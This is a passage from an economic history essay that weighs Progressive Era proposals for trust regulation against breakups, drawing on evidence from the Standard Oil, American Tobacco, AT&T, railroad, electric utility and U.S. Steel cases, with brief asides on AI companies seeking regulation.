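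They also disagreed about the Sherman Act. Roosevelt would have kept it for wrongdoers and exempted companies that submitted to the commission. Van Hise wanted to amend it so that competitors could cooperate up to the point of monopoly, as long as newcomers could still enter the business. He thought the law should define monopoly as a fixed share of the market, and he mentioned William Jennings Bryan's figure of 50 percent. The commission he proposed could have broken up a company that passed the limit if nothing else would protect the public.

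Croly wanted to repeal the Sherman Act, but he distrusted the powerful commissions meant to replace it. He argued that a business is efficient when one set of people is responsible for it. Officials who controlled rates and service would share that responsibility, and managers and officials would blame each other for failures. Public pressure would also push the officials to protect existing towns and trades from change. He preferred something like bank examination, in which officials enforce conditions that a statute has already defined. He proposed a graduated tax on high profits that might take as much as three-quarters of them. If a company stayed dominant for generations, he expected the public to take over its advantages gradually.

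### Could a commission set fair prices?

Brandeis objected that no agency could know enough to do this in ordinary industry. A commission can find out what a monopoly spends to make its product, but it has much more trouble finding out what the product should cost, because there are no competitors to compare. If it allows a reasonable profit on whatever the company spends, the company has little reason to spend less. Brandeis also thought that executives could weigh only so many decisions. The same limit would apply to commissioners, who would be responsible for several industries at once.

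Van Hise answered a similar objection from William Hornblower, a lawyer, who had warned that a price commission would control what ordinary families could afford to eat and wear. Van Hise replied that the giant corporations largely controlled this already. He also proposed that the commission act only where a monopoly or a group of cooperating firms controlled the market, and only after a complaint or its own inquiry had found a price unreasonable. Even then, it would set only a maximum or a minimum and leave the rest to competition. He expected that the threat of an order would often be enough to keep prices reasonable.

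His main evidence was the railroads. Freight rates vary with the type of goods, the quantity and the distance, and a commission has to value an enormous and complicated property to judge them. Railroad managers had said that outsiders could never do this, but by 1912 commissions were doing it with reasonable success.

This is a serious answer, but the comparison favors him because a railroad sells much the same service from year to year. A manufacturer can respond to a price ceiling by lowering quality or by bringing out a new model with no price history, so a commission would have to watch the product as well as the price. Companies could also resist a commission's demands for information. In one case the Commerce Court, which heard appeals from the railroad commission, ruled that the commission could not demand facts about business within a single state, although it needed them to judge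 rates between states. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling.

The objection applies to only part of the program. A commission needs much less knowledge to publish accounts or forbid sham competitors than to set the price of steel. The objection therefore weakens the Progressive platform of 1912 less than Van Hise's full plan.

### Wilson's warning about capture

Some executives wanted the commission even though it would have supervised them. Gary told the House committee that government control had to come, even over prices. According to a newspaper report, *Mr Gary and State Control* (1911), he said he would be glad to take the facts to a responsible authority and have it tell U.S. Steel what to charge. Van Hise lists Gary and George Perkins, the former Morgan partner who backed Roosevelt, as supporters of federal licenses for corporations that did business across state lines.

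Gary was fairly open about his reasons. He called the Sherman Act archaic and said that his company could not safely make price agreements, but that he thought it wrong to drive weaker competitors into bankruptcy. He also told the committee that small companies cut prices and forced large ones to follow. A commission that approved prices could have solved both problems for him. The minimum prices in Van Hise's plan would have been especially useful to a company like his.

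In *Benevolence, or Justice?* Wilson claimed that Roosevelt had taken his idea for a commission to regulate large firms from the men who ran U.S. Steel. Roosevelt denied that more than one of them supported him. Wilson answered that he was talking about their ideas and did not care about their money. Wilson's argument is weak, because a plan may be good even if the people it regulates like it, and Roosevelt had asked Congress for such a commission while he was president, before Gary testified.

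Wilson's argument about incentives is much better. If the government tells large companies how to run their business, he reasoned, they have more reason to get control of the government. "What a prize it would be to capture!" he wrote. This is now called regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the firms it was set up to supervise. He compared the arrangement to a partnership in which the government was the senior partner but the trusts had the energy and most of the talent. Success would also give a monopoly the sanction of law, which it could not get on its own.

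Roosevelt had seen part of the problem. At Osawatomie he said that nobody could control corporations effectively while they remained active in politics, and he called for strictly enforced laws against corporate political spending. The Progressive Party also promised to limit campaign contributions, register lobbyists and bar federal appointees from holding office in party organizations. These measures address bribery and campaign money, but they do less to keep a commission from depending on the companies for information or slowly coming to see the industry as the companies' managers do.

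Some of Van Hise's evidence was awkward for his own case for regulation. The courts protected railroad property so strongly that commissions lowered rates cautiously, to avoid having their orders reversed. He wrote that if either side had gained an advantage from commission rule, the corporations had. He still thought the public was better off. Before the commissions, legislators had threatened railroads with hostile bills to extort money, and railroad officials had felt obliged to bribe them. A commission might reduce one kind of corruption while opening the way to another, and only decades of experience could show which effect was larger.

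### Why business favored regulation

Historians later disagreed about what Gary and Perkins were doing. Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the great mergers had failed to give their organizers control of their markets. In his account, competition was growing, and leading businessmen turned to the federal government for the stability they could not create themselves, so regulation was largely their achievement. Critics now apply this interpretation to AI companies that ask for rules.

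U.S. Steel's shrinking market share and its dinners fit Kolko's account well, and railroads offer earlier support. The Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, quotes a Pennsylvania Railroad director who in 1877 called for the federal government to fix rates and enforce them with criminal penalties. It reports that by 1879 the executives who ran pools, in which railroads agreed to share traffic or revenue, generally believed that these agreements could not last without government enforcement. The publisher has a political interest in the story, but the executives' statements are still evidence of what they wanted.

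Other companies fought regulation. Van Hise describes long and bitter resistance to railroad commissions and pure food laws, and says that Congress passed meat inspection only after the government agreed to pay for it. This resistance is hard to reconcile with a general business campaign for regulation, although a company may fight a law and then try to shape it once it looks inevitable.

Martin Sklar's *The Corporate Reconstruction of American Capitalism* (1988) offered a rival reading. Sklar saw a broad movement of business leaders, politicians and intellectuals trying to fit the law to an economy that large corporations now managed. Most corporate leaders wanted legal certainty and some room to cooperate, but they did not want the state to direct their investments and prices. Roosevelt's later program went further toward state direction than they liked, and Sklar thought the settlement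 Wilson reached in 1914 suited them better.

The two readings differ most over how much power business wanted the government to have. Gary's willingness to accept price control supports Kolko, but Gary called his position radical, and he spoke for a company that feared prosecution. The government sued it four months later. Sklar's account seems to explain more of the evidence, because it includes both the executives who asked for a commission and the many who fought one.

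## What happened when trusts were broken up

Brandeis expected that dividing a trust would restore competition if the separation was real. Van Hise expected the pieces to keep setting prices together, while the public lost the savings of large-scale production. The government divided two of the biggest trusts, Standard Oil and American Tobacco, in 1911, and economists still disagree about what that achieved. They have better data on the 1984 breakup of the telephone company AT&T.

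### Standard Oil before and after the decree

Standard was already losing market share when the Supreme Court ruled against it. Its share of American refining capacity fell from 82 percent in 1899 to 64 percent in 1911. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, attributes the decline to oil discoveries in Texas, Oklahoma, Kansas and California. These western and Gulf fields produced 7 percent of the country's crude oil in 1899 and nearly two-thirds by 1909. Standard had held rivals back in the older fields by controlling the pipelines, but Gulf Oil, the Texas Company and others built their own in the new ones. Between 1906 and 1911 Standard sold 31 percent of the country's fuel oil, down from 85 percent in 1899, though it still sold 66 percent of the gasoline and 75 percent of the kerosene.

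Crandall concludes that the decree might have helped before 1900 but was unnecessary by 1911. He had consulted for Microsoft, which was fighting a breakup order when he wrote. The market shares support his view of the national trend but are less convincing for the Midwest, where Standard still controlled nearly all the crude oil from Ohio, Indiana and Illinois at the time of the trial.

The decree split the company into 34 companies by the usual count (Crandall counts 38), all with the same owners at first. In *Trust Dissolution* (1919), Thompson called this kind of arrangement a "community of interests", in which a small group held a majority of the stock in each company and relied on that common stake to keep the companies working together. He listed it as a new form of monopoly control that had grown out of the courts' own dissolution plans.

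The breakup split Standard Oil along the lines of its old corporate structure, whether or not the result made commercial sense. Ten of the new companies refined oil, but they were far apart and unlikely to compete with each other soon. Standard of California had pipelines and a sales network, while Standard of Kansas had neither. Standard argued in court that many of the pieces could not survive alone and that the pipelines would lose the advantages of a single network. The court rejected this argument, and the predicted damage did not occur.

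By 1920 Standard Oil's successors together refined about half of the country's crude oil. Their combined share had fallen by about 2 percent a year before the 1911 decree and fell by about 2.7 percent a year after it, which Crandall reads as the old trend continuing. In the East their share was still 78 percent, compared with 80 percent in 1911. These totals measure market power only if the successors acted as one company, and nobody has shown how long they did.

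### Oil prices and share values

Consumers saw no clear benefit in fuel prices. Gasoline rose from 13.4 cents a gallon in 1909 to 26 cents in 1917, as Americans bought cars and the First World War increased exports. Kerosene fell to 6 cents by 1911, then returned to about 9 cents and stayed there through 1917. The inflation-adjusted price of crude oil was back at its 1911 level by 1923.

Crandall tried to separate the effect of the decree from other changes at the time. Using annual data from 1889 to 1917, he estimated how crude oil output and prices depended on national income, electricity production, the new oil fields and whether the year was after 1911. He found no statistically significant effect on price and a marginally significant drop in output.

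The test is weak, however. It covers only six years after the decree, half of them wartime. It also uses crude oil prices, because he lacked annual gasoline and kerosene prices for the whole period. Standard was the main buyer of crude, so a successful breakup should have raised its price. His estimates pointed that way, but they were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

If investors had expected the breakup to end Standard's monopoly profits, its stock should have fallen relative to the market. Burns (1977), in *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting*, found that the stock rose more after the Supreme Court decision than it had fallen when the government sued in 1906. Burns thought investors had recognized the decree as harmless. Crandall repeated the analysis with monthly data. The stock lost 10.9 percent relative to the market in the month of the lawsuit and recovered about half of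 that within five months. He estimated a total loss of about 8 percent over the months following the filing, the trial court's decision and the Supreme Court's ruling. *Titan Agonistes* (2004) reports that the main events of the case had no statistically significant effect on shareholders, while John D. Rockefeller's personal fortune tripled after the ruling.

Investors evidently did not expect to lose much. They may have thought that the original company had little market power left in the fastest-growing regions, that the separate companies would go on cooperating, and perhaps also that they would be better run. A breakup that freed managers from a cautious head office could both raise share values and benefit the public.

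### New refining methods

The best-known story about the breakup concerns thermal cracking, which uses heat to get much more gasoline from a barrel of crude. William Burton, head of production at Standard Oil of Indiana, invented it around 1909. *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (Scherer 2011) reports that the Indiana company asked headquarters in New York for $1 million to develop the process, but headquarters refused because the project seemed too risky. The project went ahead only after the Indiana company became independent. Refiners, many of them under license, made 91 million barrels of gasoline with the Burton process between 1913 and 1920.

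Scherer takes New York's refusal from two later histories, and the sequence of events supports the story. But the refusal does not prove that the breakup was necessary, because New York might have changed its mind as demand for gasoline grew. American factories made 43,000 cars in 1907 and 356,000 in 1912.

In the count that Scherer uses, refining patents did not grow during Standard's years of dominance and stayed below their 1865–69 level. They rose substantially after the breakup. Standard's own companies produced at most 12 percent of the refining patents issued from 1875 to 1899. Standard's proudest achievement, a method of removing sulfur from Ohio crude, began with an outside inventor, Herman Frasch, whose company Standard bought, though Standard then spent about $200,000 making the method work.

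*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer 2022) compares oil-related technologies with others in the same broad patent classes. From 1913 the oil-related fields pulled ahead, gaining on average 14.9 percent more patents than the comparison fields. Because the early records have gaps, the paper identifies oil-related fields from 1930s patents, which may favor fields that the car boom had made important to the oil industry, regardless of what the courts did.

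Taylor, in *Do court-ordered breakups spur innovation?*, controlled directly for demand, using refining patents from 1876 to 1922. Growth in oil output explained patenting well, and the breakup had no detectable effect. In a longer series, to 1957, Taylor found more patents after the breakup but could not cleanly separate this increase from a general upward trend. The evidence that the breakup encouraged invention is therefore only suggestive, and Burton's case is the most concrete part of it.

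### How long competition took

Comanor and Scherer (1995), in *Rewriting History*, give the most favorable assessment of the decree and follow its effects for the longest period. They compared market shares, productivity, plant size, profit margins and trade in oil refining and steel from 1899 to 1939, since the government broke up Standard Oil but failed to break up U.S. Steel. At first the two industries performed much alike. By the 1930s competition among refiners had intensified, and the former Standard companies had stopped losing market share. Competition in steel stayed mild, and U.S. Steel kept prices high while smaller firms took its customers.

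By this account, real competition took about twenty years to arrive. Comanor and Scherer conclude that the breakup did little harm in the short run and had a "decidedly positive" effect in the long run. A comparison of two industries cannot rule out other causes, and oil benefited from a booming new market. Still, the result is evidence against Roosevelt's fear that dissolution would cripple American industry.

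### American Tobacco

In 1910 the tobacco trust made 86 percent of the country's cigarettes, 85 percent of its plug tobacco and 96 percent of its snuff. Many of the trust's businesses, unlike the oil companies, had no natural boundaries between them. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower court to work out a plan for breaking up the trust. The plan, approved in November 1911, divided the cigarette brands so that American Tobacco had 37 percent of output, Liggett & Myers 28 percent and Lorillard 15 percent. When critics objected that this left too few firms, and that the trust's large stockholders were still prominent in all three, the judges answered that they were a court of law and not a commerce commission.

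The companies competed hard, but mostly through advertising. According to Crandall, the average inflation-adjusted price of ordinary cigarettes rose about 10 percent between 1910 and 1913, while that of the more expensive Turkish brands fell about 6 percent. Farmers received 5 percent more for their tobacco in 1911–15 than in the previous five years, while consumer prices rose by more. From 1912 to 1949 the four leading cigarette companies earned an average of 17.5 percent on their tangible net worth, about what the trust had earned between 1898 and 1908. Burns found in a later study that investors recovered essentially everything they had lost on the news of the lawsuit and the ruling.

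This is the clearest failure among the early breakups. Much as Van Hise had predicted, moving from one seller to a few did not bring price competition. But the result does not support his preferred remedy, because the decree left the same owners in place and did nothing to bring in new ones.

Crandall found little sign of lower prices or higher output in most of the other landmark cases he studied. In the 1940s, for example, the government forced the big film companies to give up their theaters, and he found no gain in output and possibly higher prices. He made one exception, for AT&T.

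### AT&T

AT&T's Bell System was a regulated monopoly with about a million employees. It provided more than 85 percent of local telephone service, about 85 percent of long-distance service and 82 percent of telephone equipment. Its control of local lines protected its other businesses, because rivals needed those lines to reach customers for long-distance calls and telephones. The Justice Department sued in 1974, after years of complaints that Bell refused to connect its competitors.

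In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies. From 1984 seven independent regional companies ran the local networks. They had to treat all long-distance carriers equally and could not make equipment. AT&T kept long-distance service, manufacturing and Bell Laboratories, its research division. The local companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing arm in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986.

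To study what happened to invention, Watzinger and Schnitzer compared the narrow fields in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with neighboring fields in which it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until the settlement and then diverged. From 1982 to 1990, the fields where Bell had been active produced 19 percent more patents than expected from the comparison (margin of error 7 to 31 percent), or about 1,065 extra patents a year.

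Other companies accounted for the whole increase. Bell and its successors filed about 24 percent fewer patents than a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that together had matched Bell's earlier record. But the Bell companies produced more patents that later inventors cited heavily, so the feared collapse of Bell Laboratories did not happen.

Computing was also booming in the 1980s, which could have produced the same pattern. Watzinger and Schnitzer dropped software and data-processing patents and still found an increase of 16 percent. The result was similar when they used foreign equipment makers' patents to identify telephone-related fields. The industry's research spending also rose from about 4 to 6 percent of sales. These checks make a coincidence unlikely, although patents do not measure what customers gained. Some of the gains went abroad because foreign manufacturers took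 part of the newly open market.

Crandall accepts that competition improved but thinks the breakup was "overkill", since a rule requiring equal access to local lines would have had the same effect. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that decades of conduct rules and regulation by the Federal Communications Commission had not opened the market. Crandall himself supports their point when he reports that the commission tried and failed to regulate connections between carriers in the 1970s.

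His point about the burden of the decree is stronger. Supervision continued after the breakup because the regional companies were barred from certain businesses and had to ask the court for exceptions. They filed 35 to 40 requests a year at first, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old. Congress ended the arrangement in 1996.

### State antitrust laws

Breakups were rare, and most antitrust law worked by forbidding conduct. Thirty-nine states passed antitrust laws in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. *Competitive Effects of State Antitrust Laws* (Schaller, 2025) tests what these laws achieved without relying on a few famous cases. It uses manufacturing censuses from 1850 to 1940 to compare states before and after they adopted a law with states that had none.

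The number of factories and workshops rose by about 10 percent after a state passed its antitrust law. Evidence on ownership suggests that existing firms opened most of the new ones. Patenting increased, but profits and employment did not change. Labor's share of income fell by about 4 percent, and by 7 percent in industries where trusts operated, which Schaller takes as a sign that dominant firms kept their power. Stricter laws and heavier enforcement did not clearly produce better results.

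A falling labor share can also come from mechanization, so it is only indirect evidence of market power. The comparison may also understate the laws' effect, since a national company that changed its behavior because of one state's law might have changed it everywhere. Even so, the results cast doubt on Wilson's hope that well-drafted rules would be enough to bring in new competitors. Standard had already shown how easily a national company could avoid a single state's law when it reorganized in New Jersey after losing in Ohio.

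Investors took state antitrust enforcement seriously. Schaller cites research by Werner Troesken showing that trust stocks fell when states enforced their laws and rose when Congress considered two federal antitrust laws. Lamoreaux argues that enforcement also makes companies more careful when they see others in court. Studies of individual breakups do not measure this effect.

### Conditions for a workable breakup

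Courts have usually divided companies along lines that already existed. Crandall counted 63 government monopolization cases between 1890 and 1996 that ended in a dissolution or a forced sale. In 43 of them the defendants had coordinated their prices or markets, and in 17 they had grown by merger. Only three involved a single company that had done neither. The judge in United Shoe Machinery refused to divide the company because it had only one plant, although it had to sell some assets fifteen years later. Standard Oil and AT&T were easier to split because Standard Oil's subsidiaries and AT&T's local companies were already separate corporations.

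According to the *Standard Oil case*, the company's lawyers argued against a breakup by saying that the common owners had created most of the plants themselves, so the combination had not joined independent rivals. This argument bears more on whether a division is fair than on whether it is practical, because a company with separate plants can be divided even if competitors never owned them.

Dividing a company cleanly does not by itself create competitors. Standard's refiners began in different regions, which helps explain why competition developed slowly. The Allies divided the German chemical company IG Farben differently after the Second World War, more because of its role in the war than for antitrust reasons. *Competition and Innovation* (2022) describes how they put plants with overlapping products and technologies into different successor companies. Patenting then rose strongly in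 the fields where the breakup had reduced concentration, and Poege finds that unrelated German firms accounted for most of the rise. The exchange of technical knowledge seems to have mattered more than rivalry in selling products.

Who owns the new companies also affects whether they compete. The 1911 decrees gave the same investors a stake in companies that were supposed to be rivals, and the tobacco companies had little reason to start a price war. Selling to outsiders avoids this problem. After the Second World War, the government sold most of its wartime aluminum plants to two newcomers, Reynolds Metals and Kaiser, instead of dividing Alcoa, the dominant producer. This gave Alcoa rivals with different owners, but it was possible only because the government had plants to sell.

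AT&T's breakup worked by separating a bottleneck that everyone needed from the businesses that depended on it. It did not make the regional companies compete for local customers. Watzinger and Schnitzer stress that other firms also had to be ready to enter. About half of the extra patents came from firms that had already patented in closely related technologies, and only about a third from firms with no earlier patents. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that authorities look for firms that are ready to enter before ordering a breakup. They leave open whether the technology companies now facing antitrust suits control a comparable bottleneck.

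Finally, a remedy has to come before the market changes too much for it to matter. Standard Oil was broken up 21 years after the Sherman Act, when the oil business had already moved west. The government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolizing computers and dropped the case in 1982, when IBM no longer sold any product it had offered in 1969.

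## What happened to the firms that were regulated or left whole

Courts never broke up most of the large firms of the Progressive Era. Commissions came to supervise the railroads, the electric companies and AT&T, the telephone company, much as Roosevelt and Van Hise had wanted for manufacturing. U.S. Steel had no regulator. It relied on an informal understanding with Roosevelt's administration, and it stayed whole after Taft's administration sued it. The history of these firms can be used to test Van Hise's hope that commissions could hold prices down and Wilson's fear that the firms would take over the commissions, though it can't show how the firms would have fared after a breakup.

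### Railroads

At first only a court could enforce the rulings of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave those rulings the force of law. The act also let the commission set maximum rates, though not minimum ones, and made the railroads keep their books in a standard form, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Hepburn Act*.

The commission could set a new rate only after condemning the old one at a hearing. The new rate had to be reasonable, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Hepburn Act*, Congress gave no standard for judging that. The courts therefore applied a rule from the Supreme Court's 1898 decision striking down Nebraska's limits on freight charges. Under this rule, a railroad could claim a "fair return" on the fair value of its property. The rule was partly circular, because railroad property is worth more when the railroad may charge more.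 Phenomenal World's *After Antitrust* (2025), which argues for price regulation over antitrust suits, adds that the rule gave owners more than they needed to stay in business. The Court gave up the rule in 1944.

From 1910, a railroad that wanted to raise its rates had to prove that the increase was reasonable. The railroads brought a series of large cases between 1910 and 1917, and the commission repeatedly turned them down even though the railroads' costs were rising. Financial History (2024) gives a milder account, in which the commission tended to grant less than the railroads asked, and only after long delays.

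The railroads' finances weakened between 1906 and 1914. According to a contemporary article, *The Interstate Commerce Commission and the Railroads*, gross earnings per mile rose 21 percent over that period, but operating expenses and taxes rose 35 percent, and the net return on property investment fell from 5.39 to 3.99 percent. In October 1915 receivers were running 42,000 miles of line for bankrupt companies. By refusing rate increases, the commission kept the railroads from passing their higher costs on to shippers, though it did not cause the rise in costs. Part of the fall in the rate of return came from new investment of nearly $12,000 a mile.

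Kolko had a different view of who benefited, arguing in a 1965 book that the railroads had been the most important supporters of federal regulation since 1877. As Harbeson (1967) summarizes the argument in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, the companies wanted stable rates and profits, and they expected federal officials to be easier to influence than state ones. Harbeson questioned part of this argument. The railroads liked a 1903 law that banned secret discounts from published rates, but nobody had shown that it led to significantly higher published rates or to unreasonable earnings.

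Share prices offer another test of whether regulation helped the railroads, since investors lose money when they misjudge a law. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that railroad stocks rose when Congress created the commission in 1887 and fell in the 1890s when the courts cut back its powers. That fits Kolko's view that the commission helped railroads enforce cartel-like agreements. By contrast, Mullin (2000), in *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, found that several of the commission's decisions between 1910 and 1917 caused significant losses for shareholders, and that the federal takeover in 1917 brought them large gains.

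Both findings can be right. Investors in the 1890s expected the commission to steady rates among competing railroads, while the commission of 1910 had the power to refuse a rate increase and used it. Even if the railroads helped to create the commission, we can't infer from that whom it served twenty years later.

The commission regulated railroad rates until 1980, and it regulated trucking rates as well. By 1980 railroad profits were so low that many observers feared the government would have to take the companies over, according to Brookings' *The Success of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980*. The Staggers Act removed most of the controls, and the industry's finances recovered. Shippers gained too, as average freight rates fell 46 percent after inflation between 1982 and 1996. The GW Regulatory Studies Center attributes at least a third of that drop to deregulation. These results suggest that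 rate control lasted too long, but they are weaker evidence that it was a mistake from the start, because trucks competed with railroads on many routes by 1980 and had not in 1906.

### Electric companies

Cities first relied on competition to control electric companies, and gave franchises to several of them. According to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), the firms built too much, ran into financial trouble and ended up under a few large owners. Many reformers then wanted cities to own the electricity supply, but the industry preferred state regulation. Samuel Insull, a utility magnate, wrote in 1910 that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted" to prevent city ownership.

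Wisconsin and New York created powerful state commissions in 1907, and other states copied Wisconsin's. According to a Cato Institute history, the Wisconsin commission could fix rates and control new capacity and the sale of securities. It could also keep out rivals, because a new company needed a certificate of "public convenience and necessity." A city could still end a franchise by buying the company's assets. This kind of utility regulation controls a firm's prices, access and service quality but lets it stay large.

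In 1962, George Stigler and Claire Friedland found little evidence that state commissions lowered electricity prices. Most economists had assumed that the commissions kept rates well below monopoly levels, even though the industry had asked to be regulated. About a third of the states still had no commission in 1920, so Stigler and Friedland could compare prices in regulated and unregulated states in the early 1920s. After they allowed for differences in income, urbanization, fuel prices and access to cheap hydroelectric power, prices differed by less than 5 percent, which could easily have been chance. They inferred that customers and capital could move too easily for a commission to change prices much.

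Stigler and Friedland's arithmetic was wrong. The economist Sam Peltzman repeated the calculation with the original data for an essay in the Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had coded regulated states as 10 instead of the usual 1, which made the estimated effect look ten times too small. They had also used base-10 logarithms instead of natural logarithms, which shrank it by a further factor of about 2.3. By the corrected estimate, regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half.

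The corrected estimate is still not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with both a large benefit and none. There were only 48 states to compare, and a yes-or-no measure of regulation treats an aggressive commission the same as a passive one. People who cite the study as proof that utility regulation does nothing are therefore relying on a mistake, although the correction does not prove that regulation worked. Peltzman thinks the study mattered mainly because it got economists to measure the effects of regulation at all.

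Many other tests followed. A 1972 survey by the economist Jordan found that regulation made little difference in industries that would have been monopolies anyway, such as electricity. In industries where firms would otherwise have competed, especially transportation, it usually raised prices and reduced output. Stigler had explained this kind of result a year earlier with a theory of capture. In a passage quoted by Coglianese, he wrote that an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit." Each producer has a lot at stake and a few producers can organize easily, while each customer loses only a little and has no good reason to follow the details.

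Peltzman and Gary Becker later revised the theory so that regulators answer to several groups at once, and Stigler came to accept this. The revised theory better fits the railroad commission's refusals after 1910, because shippers were often businesses with a lot at stake. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes that Stigler's argument describes some regulation, but that regulation is not always worse than the problem it is meant to fix.

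A regulator can also fail without being on the industry's side. A commission usually lets a utility charge enough to cover its operating costs plus a set percentage of the value of its equipment. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this rule rewards unnecessary spending. Suppose investors require a return of 8 percent and the commission allows 9. Every extra $100 million of equipment then brings the owners $1 million a year more than they require, even if a cheaper method would have done the same job.

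Economists still argue about how much this matters in practice. Residential rates at investor-owned utilities rose from 8.53 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2000 to 16.50 cents in 2024, and publicly owned utilities charged less every year. Some of that gap exists because public utilities can usually borrow more cheaply. Competition has not clearly done better than regulation either. Households in states that opened their electricity markets pay about 6 percent more than households in states that kept the old system, according to a Phenomenal World article that argues for public power.

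The state commissions also had little power over out-of-state holding companies that owned the electric utilities they regulated. Promoters stacked one holding company on top of another, so that a small investment at the top controlled many utilities and ordinary investors carried most of the risk. The biggest of these groups went bankrupt in the Depression. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 broke up the groups, generally limiting each to one connected system, and extended federal regulation to the industry. The local utilities kept their monopolies and their state regulators. The politicians of 1912 had mostly presented breakup and regulation as alternatives, but in electricity Congress used both.

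### AT&T

Facing an antitrust suit, AT&T settled with the government in December 1913. It agreed to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies and to connect the remaining independents to its long-distance lines. The telephone network stayed whole. In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge again if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved, and AT&T resumed buying them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over interstate regulation in 1934, while state commissions set local rates.

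Under this arrangement, the share of American households with a telephone rose from about 35 percent in 1920 to about 90 percent in 1970. Rising incomes explain part of the growth, but regulators also kept local service cheap. AT&T charged high prices for long-distance calls, which businesses and richer households made most often, and used the profits to hold down the price of local calls. Phenomenal World's *After Antitrust* calls the company a progressive success story for this reason and because it paid its unionized workers above-market wages.

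The same policy gave regulators a reason to keep competitors out. AT&T charged much more for long-distance calls than they cost to provide, so a new company could undercut it and take away the money that kept local service cheap. AT&T also forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its network. In 1955 the FCC upheld a ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the receiver to keep a conversation private, but a court overruled the commission. The FCC did not generally let customers connect outside equipment until 1968. MCI applied in 1963 to run a private microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis, and the FCC took six years to approve it.

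Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes the FCC of this period as an overseer of "rather secure" monopolies. That judgment is fair, but AT&T did not need to bribe or mislead anyone to stay secure, because the commission had promised the public cheap local calls and depended on AT&T to deliver them. AT&T's customers got reliable, nearly universal service but waited a long time for new equipment and cheaper long-distance calls. The government opened the market with the breakup of 1984.

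### U.S. Steel

Roosevelt's treatment of U.S. Steel came closest to his idea of a supervised good trust, though no commission supervised the company. On November 4, 1907, during a financial panic, Elbert Gary and Henry Clay Frick met with him on the company's behalf. They said that an important New York firm would fail that week unless someone bought its shares in the Tennessee Coal and Iron Company. Roosevelt did not learn the firm's name at the meeting, but the archive's summary of *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to Charles J. Bonaparte* (Roosevelt, 1907) identifies it as Moore and Schley.

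Gary and Frick assured Roosevelt that U.S. Steel had a policy of not owning more than 60 percent of the country's steel properties and that the purchase would not take it over that limit. Roosevelt replied that he could not advise them to buy, but felt it "no public duty of mine to interpose any objection." The Public's *The President and the Steel Trust* (1909) printed his account after the Senate asked why the attorney general had not prosecuted. Roosevelt took responsibility for every detail and ordered the attorney general not to give the Senate any reasons. Senator Charles Culberson said the law "was violated just the same."

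Roosevelt reviewed the purchase in one conversation and had only the buyer's word for the facts. He may have been right that the panic left no time for more, but he also attached no conditions. His consent did not protect the company for long, since the government included the purchase in its suit four years later. Firms that coordinate with only an official's informal approval still risk being sued later, which is one reason some AI developers want a formal exemption.

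Gary's dinners for rival steelmakers began the same year in response to the panic and continued after business had recovered. They ended nine months before the government sued in 1911. The federal judges who first heard the suit found that U.S. Steel had never been strong enough to control prices on its own. It had tried pools and trade meetings, and then the dinners. Two of the judges called the dinners "pools without penalties," meaning that the companies coordinated prices without fining those that deviated.

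The case ended at the U.S. Supreme Court with *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920), which the company won by four votes to three. Brandeis, who had attacked the company in print, and Justice James McReynolds did not take part. The majority wrote that the law "does not make mere size an offence." It found that U.S. Steel had hoped for a monopoly but never achieved one, and had given up its illegal meetings because they did not work. The majority also feared that dissolution would harm foreign trade and the public's investments in the company. The three dissenters answered that the company had broken the law when it was formed and for years afterward, so the usual remedy of dissolution should apply.

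The majority relied heavily on the absence of complaints. Competitors testified that U.S. Steel treated them fairly, and about 200 customers said that competition was real. The customers' testimony matters, but the competitors' is much weaker evidence, because a firm that can follow a larger rival's high prices has no reason to complain about them. Government lawyers made this point, but the majority thought it contradicted the claim that U.S. Steel oppressed its rivals.

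U.S. Steel's later decline supports the lawyers' point. By the lower court's figures, its share of domestic business fell from 50.1 to 40.9 percent in its first ten years, and eight competitors grew faster. *Losing to Win* (McCraw and Reinhardt 1989) reports that its share of the American market fell from two-thirds in 1901 to one-third by the 1930s, and attributes the loss to Gary's desire for stable prices, his fear of antitrust suits and the company's weak organization. Gary told federal investigators in 1911 that the heads of his subsidiaries complained that his price policy was building up their competitors. He also said he was willing to let the company's share of tubes, wire and tin plate shrink.

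The threat of prosecution restrained U.S. Steel, which might otherwise have fought harder for its market. But other trusts lost market share too. McCraw and Reinhardt cite a study of 34 of them whose average share fell from 69 percent in 1905 to 45 percent in 1929.

Buyers did not get the full benefit of the new competition. Under the Pittsburgh-plus system, steelmakers everywhere charged the Pittsburgh price plus the cost of freight from Pittsburgh, even on steel from a mill near the buyer. According to an essay on the history site Bunk, U.S. Steel set the American steel price for six decades and was the last to cut prices in a recession and the last to raise them in a boom. This kept prices steady and sheltered smaller producers. Comanor and Scherer's comparison with oil suggests that customers would eventually have done better if the government had won.

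### The early Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission might have policed practices like price-fixing over dinner, but it was weak for most of its first twenty years. Its predecessor, the Bureau of Corporations, reported in 1905 that the meatpackers' prices were reasonable and their profits not excessive. The public was so angry that Roosevelt ordered a supplement, which never appeared. Lamoreaux adds that a court refused to admit the Bureau's data as evidence in the prosecution of the packers.

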